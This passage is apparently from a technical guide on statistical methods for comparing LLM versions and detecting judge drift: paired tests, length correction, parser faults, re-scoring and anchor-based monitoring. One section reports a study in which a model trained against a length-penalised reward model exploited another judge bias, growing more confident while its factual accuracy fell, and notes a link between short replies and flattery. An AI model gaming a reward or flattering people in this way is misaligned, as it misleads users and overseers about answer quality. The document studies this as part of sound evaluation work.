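Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. With a few hundred prompts, the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Pairing helps less when each answer is either right or wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 40 pairs of models, an unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test.

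The same method works for judge scores, provided that one version of the judge scores both batches.

Each version should also answer each prompt several times. With n prompts and K answers per prompt from each version, the variance of the average difference is

(B + 2W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, and W is the variance among one version's answers to the same prompt. Suppose the true change has a standard deviation of 20 words and repeated answers have one of 40. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 6.0 words for one answer per prompt and 3.5 for four, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.0. Spending the same 400 answers per version on 400 different prompts gives 3.0, so new prompts are the better choice if the team has them. Repeats help most when prompts are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired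 comparisons, the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

Lowering the temperature would also make repeated answers more alike, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior. The team would then be testing different behavior from what its users see.

### Clustering and the smallest detectable change

Four answers to one prompt are not independent, so if a team pools 400 answers to 100 prompts and divides the standard deviation by √400, the standard error will usually be too small. Averaging the answers to each prompt first, as above, avoids this.

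Prompts can also come in groups, such as translations of one question or several questions about one document. Ignoring the grouping can make a measurement look more precise than it is. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44, about a third as large, when he did not.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resamples whole groups of paraphrases. His tests of whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behavior include sets of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A program draws 30 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all six paraphrases of each one, and recalculates the average change. It repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times, then uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

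Kaplan also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If a team's method often finds a significant change there, the method is faulty. When the method finds no change between two real versions, the report should state how large a change it could have missed. For example, an estimated increase of 2 words with an interval from −6 to 10 doesn't rule out an increase of 10 words.

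In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model's own variation rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. An overall score across traits would have missed the effect of harmful fine-tuning, because only some traits changed. A team therefore has good reason to test several metrics separately, but must then control false alarms.

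### Comparing whole distributions

An average can also hide a change. If half of a product's replies become 50 words shorter and the other half 50 words longer, the average difference is zero. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test can detect such a change because it compares the full distributions:

D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of replies with at most x words. If 40% of old replies have at most 100 words but 25% of new ones do, D is at least 0.15. With 500 independent replies in each batch, a D above about 0.086 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the team would conclude that the length distribution had changed.

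Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used this test in *You've Changed* to detect when a provider has replaced the model behind an interface. They collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. They computed simple features of each text, including word count, the share of long words, a dictionary-based sentiment score and measures of vocabulary. They also measured perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model.

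As a first check, they split each model's texts in half and compared the halves' perplexities. The test correctly found no significant difference for any of the five models. Between text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, D was 0.365, which would be significant with only about 30 texts per model.

Partial changes are harder to detect. A provider might switch models while a team is collecting answers, so that a batch contains text from both. Dima and colleagues therefore compared collections that differed only in the share of texts from the successor model. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count, the most sensitive single feature, distinguished 97% of the pairs when the shares differed by 3 percentage points and none when they differed by 2. A feature that compressed each text's embedding to one number distinguished half of the pairs even at a 10-point difference.

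These limits may not apply to separately collected batches. When two collections of 22,000 texts differed by 1 point, D for perplexity was only 0.003. Two independent samples that large would typically have a D of about 0.008 even if they came from the same model. The collections in each pair therefore probably shared most of their texts, which would also explain the sudden drop from 97% to zero. With independent batches, detection would decline more gradually.

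A significant result also doesn't show whether a change went in the expected direction. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's instructions calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and told it to ignore that line. The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. But sentiment also fell, to 0.48, when the line called it the "brightest and happiest". A report should give the size and direction of each change along with the test result.

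### Correcting for several metrics

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, as calculated earlier. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 here. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the metrics are correlated.

Dima and colleagues applied this correction across all their features and concluded that the model had changed if any feature passed the stricter threshold. With 11,000 texts, this test detected every 4-point difference in the mix. It was slightly less sensitive than word count alone, but it didn't require knowing in advance that word count would work best.

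The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when metrics overlap. Words, characters and tokens per reply are almost the same measurement, but Bonferroni counts them as three tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false alarms and detects more differences. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the metrics it flags, which suits a broad search for anything that may have changed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can apply either correction to all the comparisons an analyst runs, including any left unreported.

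Fisher's method combines the p-values from k tests into one:

Ψ = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, Ψ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.08 give Ψ = 15.2 and a combined p-value of 0.019, so three weak signals add up to a significant one. But if the three metrics are counts of words, characters and tokens, they are really one weak signal counted three times, and the correct combined p-value is still about 0.08.

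Dima and colleagues applied Fisher's method to word count, sentiment and a vocabulary measure, three metrics they call arguably independent. These could still be related, since a longer review has room for more emotional words. Bonferroni is safer unless the team has checked that its metrics are uncorrelated.

### Tests that keep the pairing

The standard K-S test assumes that all the texts are independent, but two answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If both versions answer the same prompts, differences between prompts affect both batches equally. The test still treats those differences as noise, so it can miss real changes. If the batches come from different prompts with several answers each, false alarms become more common.

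A permutation test solves this problem. For each prompt, a program randomly relabels the answers from both versions as "old" or "new", keeping the number of each the same. It then recalculates the difference or D, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of relabelings with a result at least as large as the result with the original labels.

The same shuffles can correct for testing several correlated metrics at once. The program divides each metric's difference by its standard error and records the largest result from each shuffle, ignoring the sign. A metric counts as changed if its real result, also ignoring the sign, exceeds 95% of these recorded values. Adding a near-duplicate metric hardly raises that threshold, because its result in each shuffle is close to that of the metric it duplicates.

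*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also pairs answers by prompt, ranking one answer from the provider's model among many reference answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. For the same number of calls to the provider, this test detected model substitutions more reliably than a K-S test or maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between distributions described earlier. The paper ranks answers using a reference model's word probabilities, but a team could rank them by length instead. If most new replies are longer than at least 15 of 20 saved replies to the same prompt, the model has become wordier.

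### When the score and length both rise

Some judge biases cancel out in a comparison of two versions. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots and biases do little harm as long as they are the same before and after the change. This holds for a judge that scores every answer half a point too high. But if a judge is biased toward long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the bias raises the new version's score even though the judge hasn't changed.

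*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential correction for length bias. AlpacaEval was a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with its own. The results were easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

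Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(m + c × tanh(length difference / s) + t)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The term m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and t adjusts for how hard the baseline is to beat on that instruction. The coefficient c measures the effect of length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so an answer 2,000 words longer doesn't count ten times as much as one 200 words longer.

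The next step is to set the length difference to zero, keep the other terms, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average estimates the win rate if both models wrote equally long answers. Suppose m + t = 0.2, c = 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The judge would prefer it with probability logistic(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = 69%. At equal length, the probability is logistic(0.2) = 55%.

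After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the correction brought the rankings closer to people's.

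The human votes also depended on style. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that its ranking changed when it controlled for length and markdown. More recently, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, a later benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge.

The regression can overcorrect for length when short answers are bad for another reason. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the failures to length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A product team could have the same problem if many of its short replies are refusals or have been cut off,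 so it should analyze those separately.

### An example with 400 prompts

For scores on a numerical scale, a straight-line regression is enough. For each prompt, the team subtracts the old version's score and length from the new version's, then fits

score difference = a + b × length difference

The slope b is the change in score per extra word, and a is the estimated gain at equal length.

Suppose the team uses 400 prompts and a judge that scores from 1 to 10. On average, the new version scores 0.40 points higher and writes 60 more words per response. The slope of score on length is 0.005 points per word. Length accounts for 60 × 0.005 = 0.30 points, which leaves a gain of 0.10 points.

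The standard error of that remaining gain depends on two sources of noise. If the scores typically fall 1.5 points from the fitted line, the first source contributes 1.5/√400 = 0.075. The second is uncertainty about the slope. If the length differences have a standard deviation of 90 words, the slope's standard error is 1.5/(√400 × 90) = 0.00083, which contributes 60 × 0.00083 = 0.05. Combined, they give

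√(0.075² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.09

The raw gain of 0.40 is about five standard errors from zero, so the judge clearly scored the new version higher. The 95% interval for the gain at equal length runs from about −0.08 to 0.28, so the data don't show whether the judge would still have scored it higher if the lengths had been equal. The team would need about 2,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.10.

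Equal length also has to be within the range of the data. In this example, the new version's reply is shorter than the old one's on roughly a quarter of the prompts. If it were longer on every prompt, a would describe a situation that never occurred, and the estimate would depend heavily on assuming a straight line.

### Extra length may carry real content

The correction assumes that the slope measures the judge's preference for length. But a longer answer may be more complete, and subtracting the effect of length would then remove part of a real improvement. In the example, the 0.30 points could come from padding, useful content or both.

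*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how misleading the within-question slope can be. For all six judges in its experiment, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. The paper concludes that this was because longer answers met more of the rubric's criteria. But three sets of answers averaging about 520 characters scored 0.868 on average, while three sets averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875. Adjusting this comparison with the within-question slope would have lowered the long sets' scores even though their length had not raised them.

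Human preferences also vary with length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the output designed to be better 70.3% of the time when it was usually also the longer one. After the researchers reversed which output was longer, that fell to 43.7%. The two figures average 57%, so about 13 of the original 20 points above an even split were associated with length. But *JudgmentBench* cautions that longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and that producing new outputs at a target length may also have changed their quality.

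A slope from padded copies of real answers, made as in the earlier padding test, better measures how extra words alone affect scores. If padding raised scores by only 0.002 points per word, it would account for 0.12 of the 0.40 points and leave 0.28. Rewriting answers is fairly cheap; *RATE* puts the cost of rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice at about $60.

The team should report both the raw gain and the gain at equal length. It should also have people read the pairs in which length grew most and mark whether the extra text is useful. If most of it is, the gain at equal length probably understates the improvement.

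### Effort instructions and preferred rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports one case in which judges' verdicts and text features changed together, and another in which neither changed. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Three LLM judges compared pairs of outputs without seeing the prompts' instructions about effort or rewards.

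In one experiment, the prompts differed only in whether they urged the model to do its best. Judges preferred the high-effort output 76.8% of the time, excluding ties, and the preference was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. High-effort essays were an average of 17 words longer, grant abstracts 14 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer. All three also used more rare words, even after an adjustment for length.

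The extra length may have contributed to these wins, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Judges also preferred the high-effort translations, by 61.8%, although translation length did not change much. After an adjustment for length, a separate model rated the high-effort grant abstracts higher on criteria such as feasibility and measurable impact. This supports a real improvement, but the ratings are another language model's opinion, not a judge-free result.

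In the other experiment, each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Each model's apparent preferences were inferred from its earlier repeated choices between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. Offering a preferred outcome made no clear difference. Judges chose the output produced with that offer 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations showed a significant gain.

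The text features hardly changed either. Grant abstracts were 4.7 words longer with the preferred reward. Because the interval of 1.8 to 7.5 words excluded zero, a reader could have mistaken this difference for evidence that the reward had worked, but it was not significant after correction for the number of features tested.

The same tasks and judges detected the effect of instructions in the effort experiment, so insensitive measurements are unlikely to explain the null result for rewards. A team can include a similar check by testing a prompt that it knows changes the product's answers.

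### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A length-adjusted score is riskier as a target than as a measurement. If a team trains a model to raise the score, or keeps whichever prompt scores highest, the product may start to exploit a judge bias other than length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model to earn high scores from a reward model, minus a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a team that tested only those would have missed the damage.

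Penalizing length may discourage a model from hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. Length is also linked to flattery. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A preference for short answers could therefore reward flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

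The correction for length can itself fail in ways that a simple check misses. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three of those models the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. A team should therefore check its own correction within prompts as well as across the whole batch.

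Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of existing answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem to another feature, so a product team has to examine new answers from the model after training or prompt changes. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, together with correctness. The team can cover part of that list without a judge by counting hedges and praise, and can detect a loss of accuracy by using a set of questions with known answers.

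## When the judge's score moves and the metrics do not

Suppose a product's average judge score falls from 7.6 in March to 7.1 in June, while answer length, vocabulary, layout and embedding distance all stay within their usual noise. An update to the judge is the most obvious explanation, because it can change the score but not the metrics. Three other causes can produce the same pattern: a fault in the parser that extracts the score from the judge's reply, a change in the mix of prompts, and a real decline that the metrics don't measure, such as more factual errors.

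### Parsing faults

A parser can reverse a judge's verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge labeled a small model's trivia answers with words such as CORRECT and INCORRECT. The parser searched for CORRECT first, and because INCORRECT contains that word, it recorded every INCORRECT label as CORRECT. The first run produced 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. A model that small could not have avoided every error, and the researchers had already read some of its wrong answers. They had saved all the answers, so they could fix the parser and regrade everything in minutes, without repeating the hours of generation.

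If a fault like this had been there all along, it would have affected both March and June. Something has to change for the score to move, but it needn't be the parser. A new judge version may phrase its replies in a way that a previously working parser can't read. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, more than half of each judge's failed extractions occurred because the judge wrote the score in words or reached its length limit before giving one.

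When the software finds no score in a judge's reply, the effect on the average depends on what it records instead. If it records 0, and the share of unreadable replies rises from 0 to 5%, an average of 7.6 falls to 7.22.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much such a rule can matter on program-graded multiple-choice questions about images. Llama-3.2-11B often failed to name an option clearly. Counting those answers as wrong gave it 52% accuracy, while choosing the option with the most similar spelling gave it 74% on the same answers. The spelling rule counted "The object is a nail" as a "Yes" when the question was whether a part was defective. The choice of rule made no difference for three models that answered with clear option letters. A bad rule for unreadable judge replies could likewise do no harm for months, until a new judge version strays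 from the format.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had pairs of judges debate each comparison. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their software recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, kept the previous verdict when a later one was unreadable, and didn't save the raw replies, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

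Counting parsing errors will not catch every fault. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some judges returned valid JSON with no usable content. The team should also count missing scores.

The quickest check is to run one parser over the saved raw replies from both months, which requires no new judge calls. The team can then compare the full score distributions. A sudden cluster of zeros, or the disappearance of a once-common verdict, suggests a parsing fault.

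### A changed mix of prompts

Suppose that in both months the judge scores answers to simple questions 8 on average and answers to hard questions 6 on average. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 45%, the overall average falls from 7.6 to 7.1, although neither the judge nor the product has changed. The metrics stay flat if answers to the two kinds of question have similar length and layout.

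Using the same prompts in both months rules this out. A team that can only score live traffic should compare the averages within each group of prompts, or weight June's group averages by March's proportions. Here the weighting gives 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, so the drop disappears. The method for sorting prompts into groups must also stay the same. If a language model does the sorting, an update to it could make the mix appear to change.

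### Errors that the metrics do not register

Answers can get worse while the metrics stay flat, so a drop in the judge's score may be correct. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether a fixed procedure could find answers that their source documents don't support. The procedure combined the embedding distance between answer and documents, a small model's estimate of whether the documents imply the answer, and a word-by-word comparison.

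The embedding method worked well on artificial errors, which Sinha made by swapping in an answer to a different question. With a cutoff that caught 96% of them, it flagged no correct answers. But on real errors by ChatGPT, a cutoff that caught about 95% also flagged every correct answer. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the real errors and flagged only 7% of the correct answers. At a cutoff that caught the same share of errors, the embedding method would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers.

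*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which four models' answers had a cosine similarity of more than 99% with reference summaries, but an automatic test found logical entailment in only 3% to 9% of answers. The test classed most of the rest as neutral, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since an answer can add true details. The high similarity may reflect an encoder that rates almost any two texts as similar, as DeBERTa did with random Reddit comments. Either way, a similarity that close to the maximum leaves little room for the metric to show a decline.

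### How strongly the pattern points to the judge

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the team has ruled out the parser and the prompt mix as causes. Before seeing the data, it thought there was a 20% chance that the judge had changed, a 20% chance that the product had got worse, and a 60% chance of neither. It treats both happening at once as too rare to matter. It also estimates how often each of the three cases would lead to a lower score with flat metrics.

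| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the pattern | Prior × pattern | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge changed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Product got worse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation is its number in the fourth column divided by the column's total, 0.23. The probability that the judge changed rises from 20% to 61%, so the pattern points to the judge. But there is still a 26% chance that the product got worse, and a team that always blamed the judge would miss those declines.

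The result also depends on the team's situation. If the team runs its own fixed copy of the judge, the prior might be only 0.02 for a changed judge and 0.78 for neither, which makes a worse product the most likely explanation, at 53%. If instead the product's usual faults are factual errors, which the metrics rarely register, the probability that a worse product would produce this pattern might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of a changed judge is then 48%, and that of a worse product is 41%.

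### Re-scoring the old answers

The deciding test is to have the current judge score the stored March answers. Let J1 be the March judge and J2 the June judge, each including its prompt, settings and parser. The team already has J1(old), the March judge's average for the March answers, and J2(new), the June judge's average for the June answers. Adding and subtracting J2(old) splits the change into two parts:

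J2(new) − J1(old) = [J2(new) − J2(old)] + [J2(old) − J1(old)]

J2(new) − J2(old) uses one judge for both sets of answers, so it measures the change in the product. J2(old) − J1(old) uses one set of answers for both judges, so it measures the change in the judge. If the June judge gives the March answers an average of 7.2, then

7.1 − 7.6 = (7.1 − 7.2) + (7.2 − 7.6) = −0.1 − 0.4

The judge accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5-point fall.

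The team should calculate a margin of error for both parts, using paired differences as in the previous section. Suppose there are 500 prompts. If the two judges' scores for the same answer differ with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the judge's part has a standard error of 1.2/√500 ≈ 0.05, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the −0.4. If the June judge's scores for old and new answers to the same prompt differ with a standard deviation of 1.5, the product's part has a standard error of 0.07. Its 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.03, so the data don't show whether the product got worse.

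Re-scoring 500 stored answers costs less than a dollar at the price Li gives for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about $0.0016 per call.

The split depends on which judge scores both sets. If the March judge is still available, the team can calculate J1(new) and write

J2(new) − J1(old) = [J1(new) − J1(old)] + [J2(new) − J1(new)]

If J1(new) is 7.4, this gives −0.2 for the product and −0.3 for the judge. The two splits agree only if the judges differ by the same amount on old and new answers. Here they don't, perhaps because the new version's explanations are less clear and the June judge gives explanations less weight. The June judge's figure for the product is more useful for a dashboard, since future scores will come from that judge. But if the two splits differ a lot, the judges are scoring by different criteria, and people should read the answers.

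As with the version changes described earlier, changing the judge can shift scores more than rankings. This happened in *Omni-Persona* (2026) when GPT-5.6-sol replaced GPT-5.4-mini as the judge of the same answers from 11 models.

A judge part of −0.4 may mean that the June judge is catching errors the March judge missed. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts marked answers to finance, math and reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its kappa with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and only 0.30 on questions it couldn't. Giving it a correct, human-written reference raised kappa on the questions it couldn't answer to 0.83. A newer judge that can answer more of the questions may therefore be right to give old answers lower scores. Re-scoring can show that the judge changed, but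 deciding which version is more accurate requires human labels or verified references.

### Why the old answers must be saved

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a repeated evaluation of code-writing models in which a judge scored the new answers in a separate run. One model's score, which estimates how often the judge approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem, fell from 96.7% to 94.0%. The later run didn't re-score the earlier answers, so there is no J2(old), and Fetanat can't separate a change in the answers from a change in the judging. A base model without the extra training served as a control, and its score barely moved. But the margin of error on that change included a shift of a few points, so the control doesn't prove that the judge was stable.

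Old answers need to be saved because generating them again can give different results. When Fetanat ran the released copies of the same three models on different hardware, the share of answers that weren't valid Python code rose from 0.4% to more than 60% for two of them. The cause remains unknown because the original study didn't keep full records of the model files and server settings. Fetanat recommends keeping the answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings, and the model files' checksums (short codes that show whether a file has changed).

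### Betting on whether the judge has changed

Re-scoring helps once someone has noticed a drop. The anchor method by Li, introduced earlier, aims to detect a changed judge as it happens.

All scores run from 0 to 1. For an anchor with human score h and judge score y, the scaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

If the judge and the human agree, g is 0.5. Before monitoring begins, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average gap is the baseline, q. During monitoring, the program picks a random anchor after every fifth live answer and has the current judge score it.

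For each scoring criterion, the program then places two imaginary bets, one that the judge has become harsher and one that it has become more lenient. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the program multiplies the money in the two bets by

harsher: 1 + λ(q − g)

more lenient: 1 − λ(q − g)

The size of the bet, λ, can differ between the two. The program sets it using only earlier anchors and keeps it small enough that the money never goes below zero. (Li's text names the two directions the wrong way round, but the formulas work as given here.)

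Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a new judge version scores every anchor 0.2 lower, so g falls to 0.4. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the money in the "harsher" bet by 1.1, and the money exceeds 100 after 49 anchors. That takes 245 live answers at one anchor per five live answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth.

The alarm goes off when the money in any bet reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100. If the judge hasn't changed, every bet is fair, so its money neither grows nor shrinks on average. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The ten bets together therefore have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the team can check them after every anchor without increasing that risk.

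The fixed-sample tests in the previous section don't have this property. Repeating one over time makes false alarms accumulate, just as testing many metrics does. Li ran a z-test after every new anchor score, comparing recent anchor gaps with the baseline. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the bets.

An older method called Page–Hinkley can avoid most false alarms if the team first tunes it on streams known to be unchanged. In Li's tests, it raised false alarms on 8% of unchanged streams, but it also detected a real version change only 8% of the time, so it was useless for detecting a change that small.

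### Deciding between the judge and the product

A separate set of bets tests for a decline in the live scores and sets off a live alarm if the scores for any criterion on any topic fall clearly below their earlier level. To save money, a cheap judge scores every live answer and the main judge scores a sample, 30% in Li's featured setup.

A harsher judge also lowers the live scores, so the live alarm may go off before the anchors have provided enough evidence. Li therefore adds a guard window of W live answers after a live alarm. The verdict is judge drift if the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the live alarm, or within W answers after it. The verdict is system drift (a worse product) only if the live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not go off before the window closes.

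For example, if the live alarm goes off at answer 700 and W is 300, an anchor alarm at answer 900 means judge drift. If no anchor alarm has gone off by answer 1,000, the verdict is that the product got worse.

Li tested the method on assistant replies and on summaries of Reddit posts, both with human ratings. Each test had 60 runs of 1,200 answers, with the change made after answer 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method reported judge drift in all 60 runs on assistant replies, typically about 500 live answers after the change. Two of these reports were probably false alarms from before the change, since a stricter count in the paper gives 97%. On summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and reported no drift in the other ten.

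The method never attributed the score change to the product in these runs, partly because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the more lenient judge and the live alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter scoring prompt described earlier was a harder test because it lowered the live scores. Li ran it 120 times on assistant replies, and the product declined in half of the runs. The method attributed the drop to the product alone in 29 runs with W = 50 and in ten with W = 300. In seven of those ten, the product had also got worse. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the method identified the judge drift in all 120 runs with W = 300. A wider window delays the finding that a product got worse, but it didn't cause the method to miss more declines.

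In these results for assistant replies, the method fails badly with too few anchors. The artificial change lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25.

| Anchors | Real version change detected | Artificial change: blamed on judge | Artificial change: blamed on product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one after every 5 live answers | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 50, one after every 20 live answers | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

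With few anchors, the method missed the small change and wrongly attributed the large one to the product in 80% of runs. A team acting on that result would have rolled back a healthy product. The number of anchors and their frequency changed together, so the table can't separate their effects, but frequency probably mattered more. In the 900 answers after the change, the judge scores only 45 anchors on the sparse schedule, compared with 180 on the more frequent one. Fifty anchors scored four times as often might do nearly as well at detecting a change that affects all texts.

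The 200-anchor setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every live answer, and the anchors account for less than a third of that. When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified the decline in 41 of 60 runs on assistant replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. In most of the other runs, it detected no drift.

### Where anchors can mislead

Human labels can go out of date. Suppose an anchor answer with a top human score quotes last year's tax allowance. An updated judge would be right to mark it down, but doing so widens the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Li recommends relabeling the anchors from time to time.

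Outdated or wrong labels can't set off the anchor alarm by themselves, because the same label is in the baseline and in every later gap and so cancels out. The average gap moves only if the judge's scores do. Bad labels matter when the team asks whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one, and they are common when a language model writes them. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

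Some texts have no single right label. When people reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, scoring a judge against the majority label marks the minority view as wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that looked best under common agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. A team should therefore keep every rater's score for each anchor, not just the majority or the average.

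Anchors may also differ from current traffic. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, Zhang and Yang measured a much smaller shift on their anchors than on ordinary proposals. A change that affects only one kind of text is even easier to miss, because Li pools all the anchors. If 10% of them are about code and the judge becomes 0.2 points harsher on code alone, the average anchor score falls by only 0.02. Adding recent examples of each major type of request helps, but the team must then calculate a new baseline with the judge it currently trusts.

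If the judge drifts and the product gets worse at the same time, Li counts a verdict of judge drift as correct. After an anchor alarm, the rule also ignores every live alarm until the team resets the baseline. A verdict of judge drift therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the product, and the team still needs to re-score old and new answers with the current judge to see whether part of the drop remains.

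Li's experiments also replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A real judge varies between runs, so a baseline from a single run will be slightly off. Over a long period, even a small error could set off the alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces this risk.

### What to check, in order

When the score has moved and the metrics haven't, a team can work through these steps:

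1. Run the same parser on both periods' saved judge replies, and compare the missing scores and the distributions. If the drop disappears, fix the parser and stop.
2. Confirm that the metrics are really flat. A script that reads March's file again in June will also show no change.
3. Compare scores on the same prompts, or within the same groups of prompts. If the drop disappears, the mix of prompts caused it.
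4. Look for recorded changes to the judge's model name, version, prompt and settings. Finding none doesn't clear the judge, since a provider can change a model without renaming it.
5. Have the current judge score the stored old answers and the new answers in one session, at least twice. Calculate the judge's part and the product's part of the change, with a margin of error for each.
6. If the judge's part is clear, run the 200-call audit described earlier before relying on the new judge. Then set a new anchor baseline.
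7. If the product's part is clear, have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which, and check the facts. They should read a random sample as well as the largest drops, because some of the largest drops will be noise.
8. If neither part is clear, work out how large a decline the data could have missed. If a decline of that size would matter, score more prompts before deciding.

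## When the metrics move and the judge's score does not

Suppose the measured number of headings doubles between the March and June answers, but the judge's average stays at 7.6. There are three possible explanations. The answers may have changed in a way that the rubric is right not to score, such as writing "sign in" instead of "log in". They may have changed in a way that matters to users but that the judge can't detect. Or the answers may be much the same as before, and an error in computing the metric changed the count.

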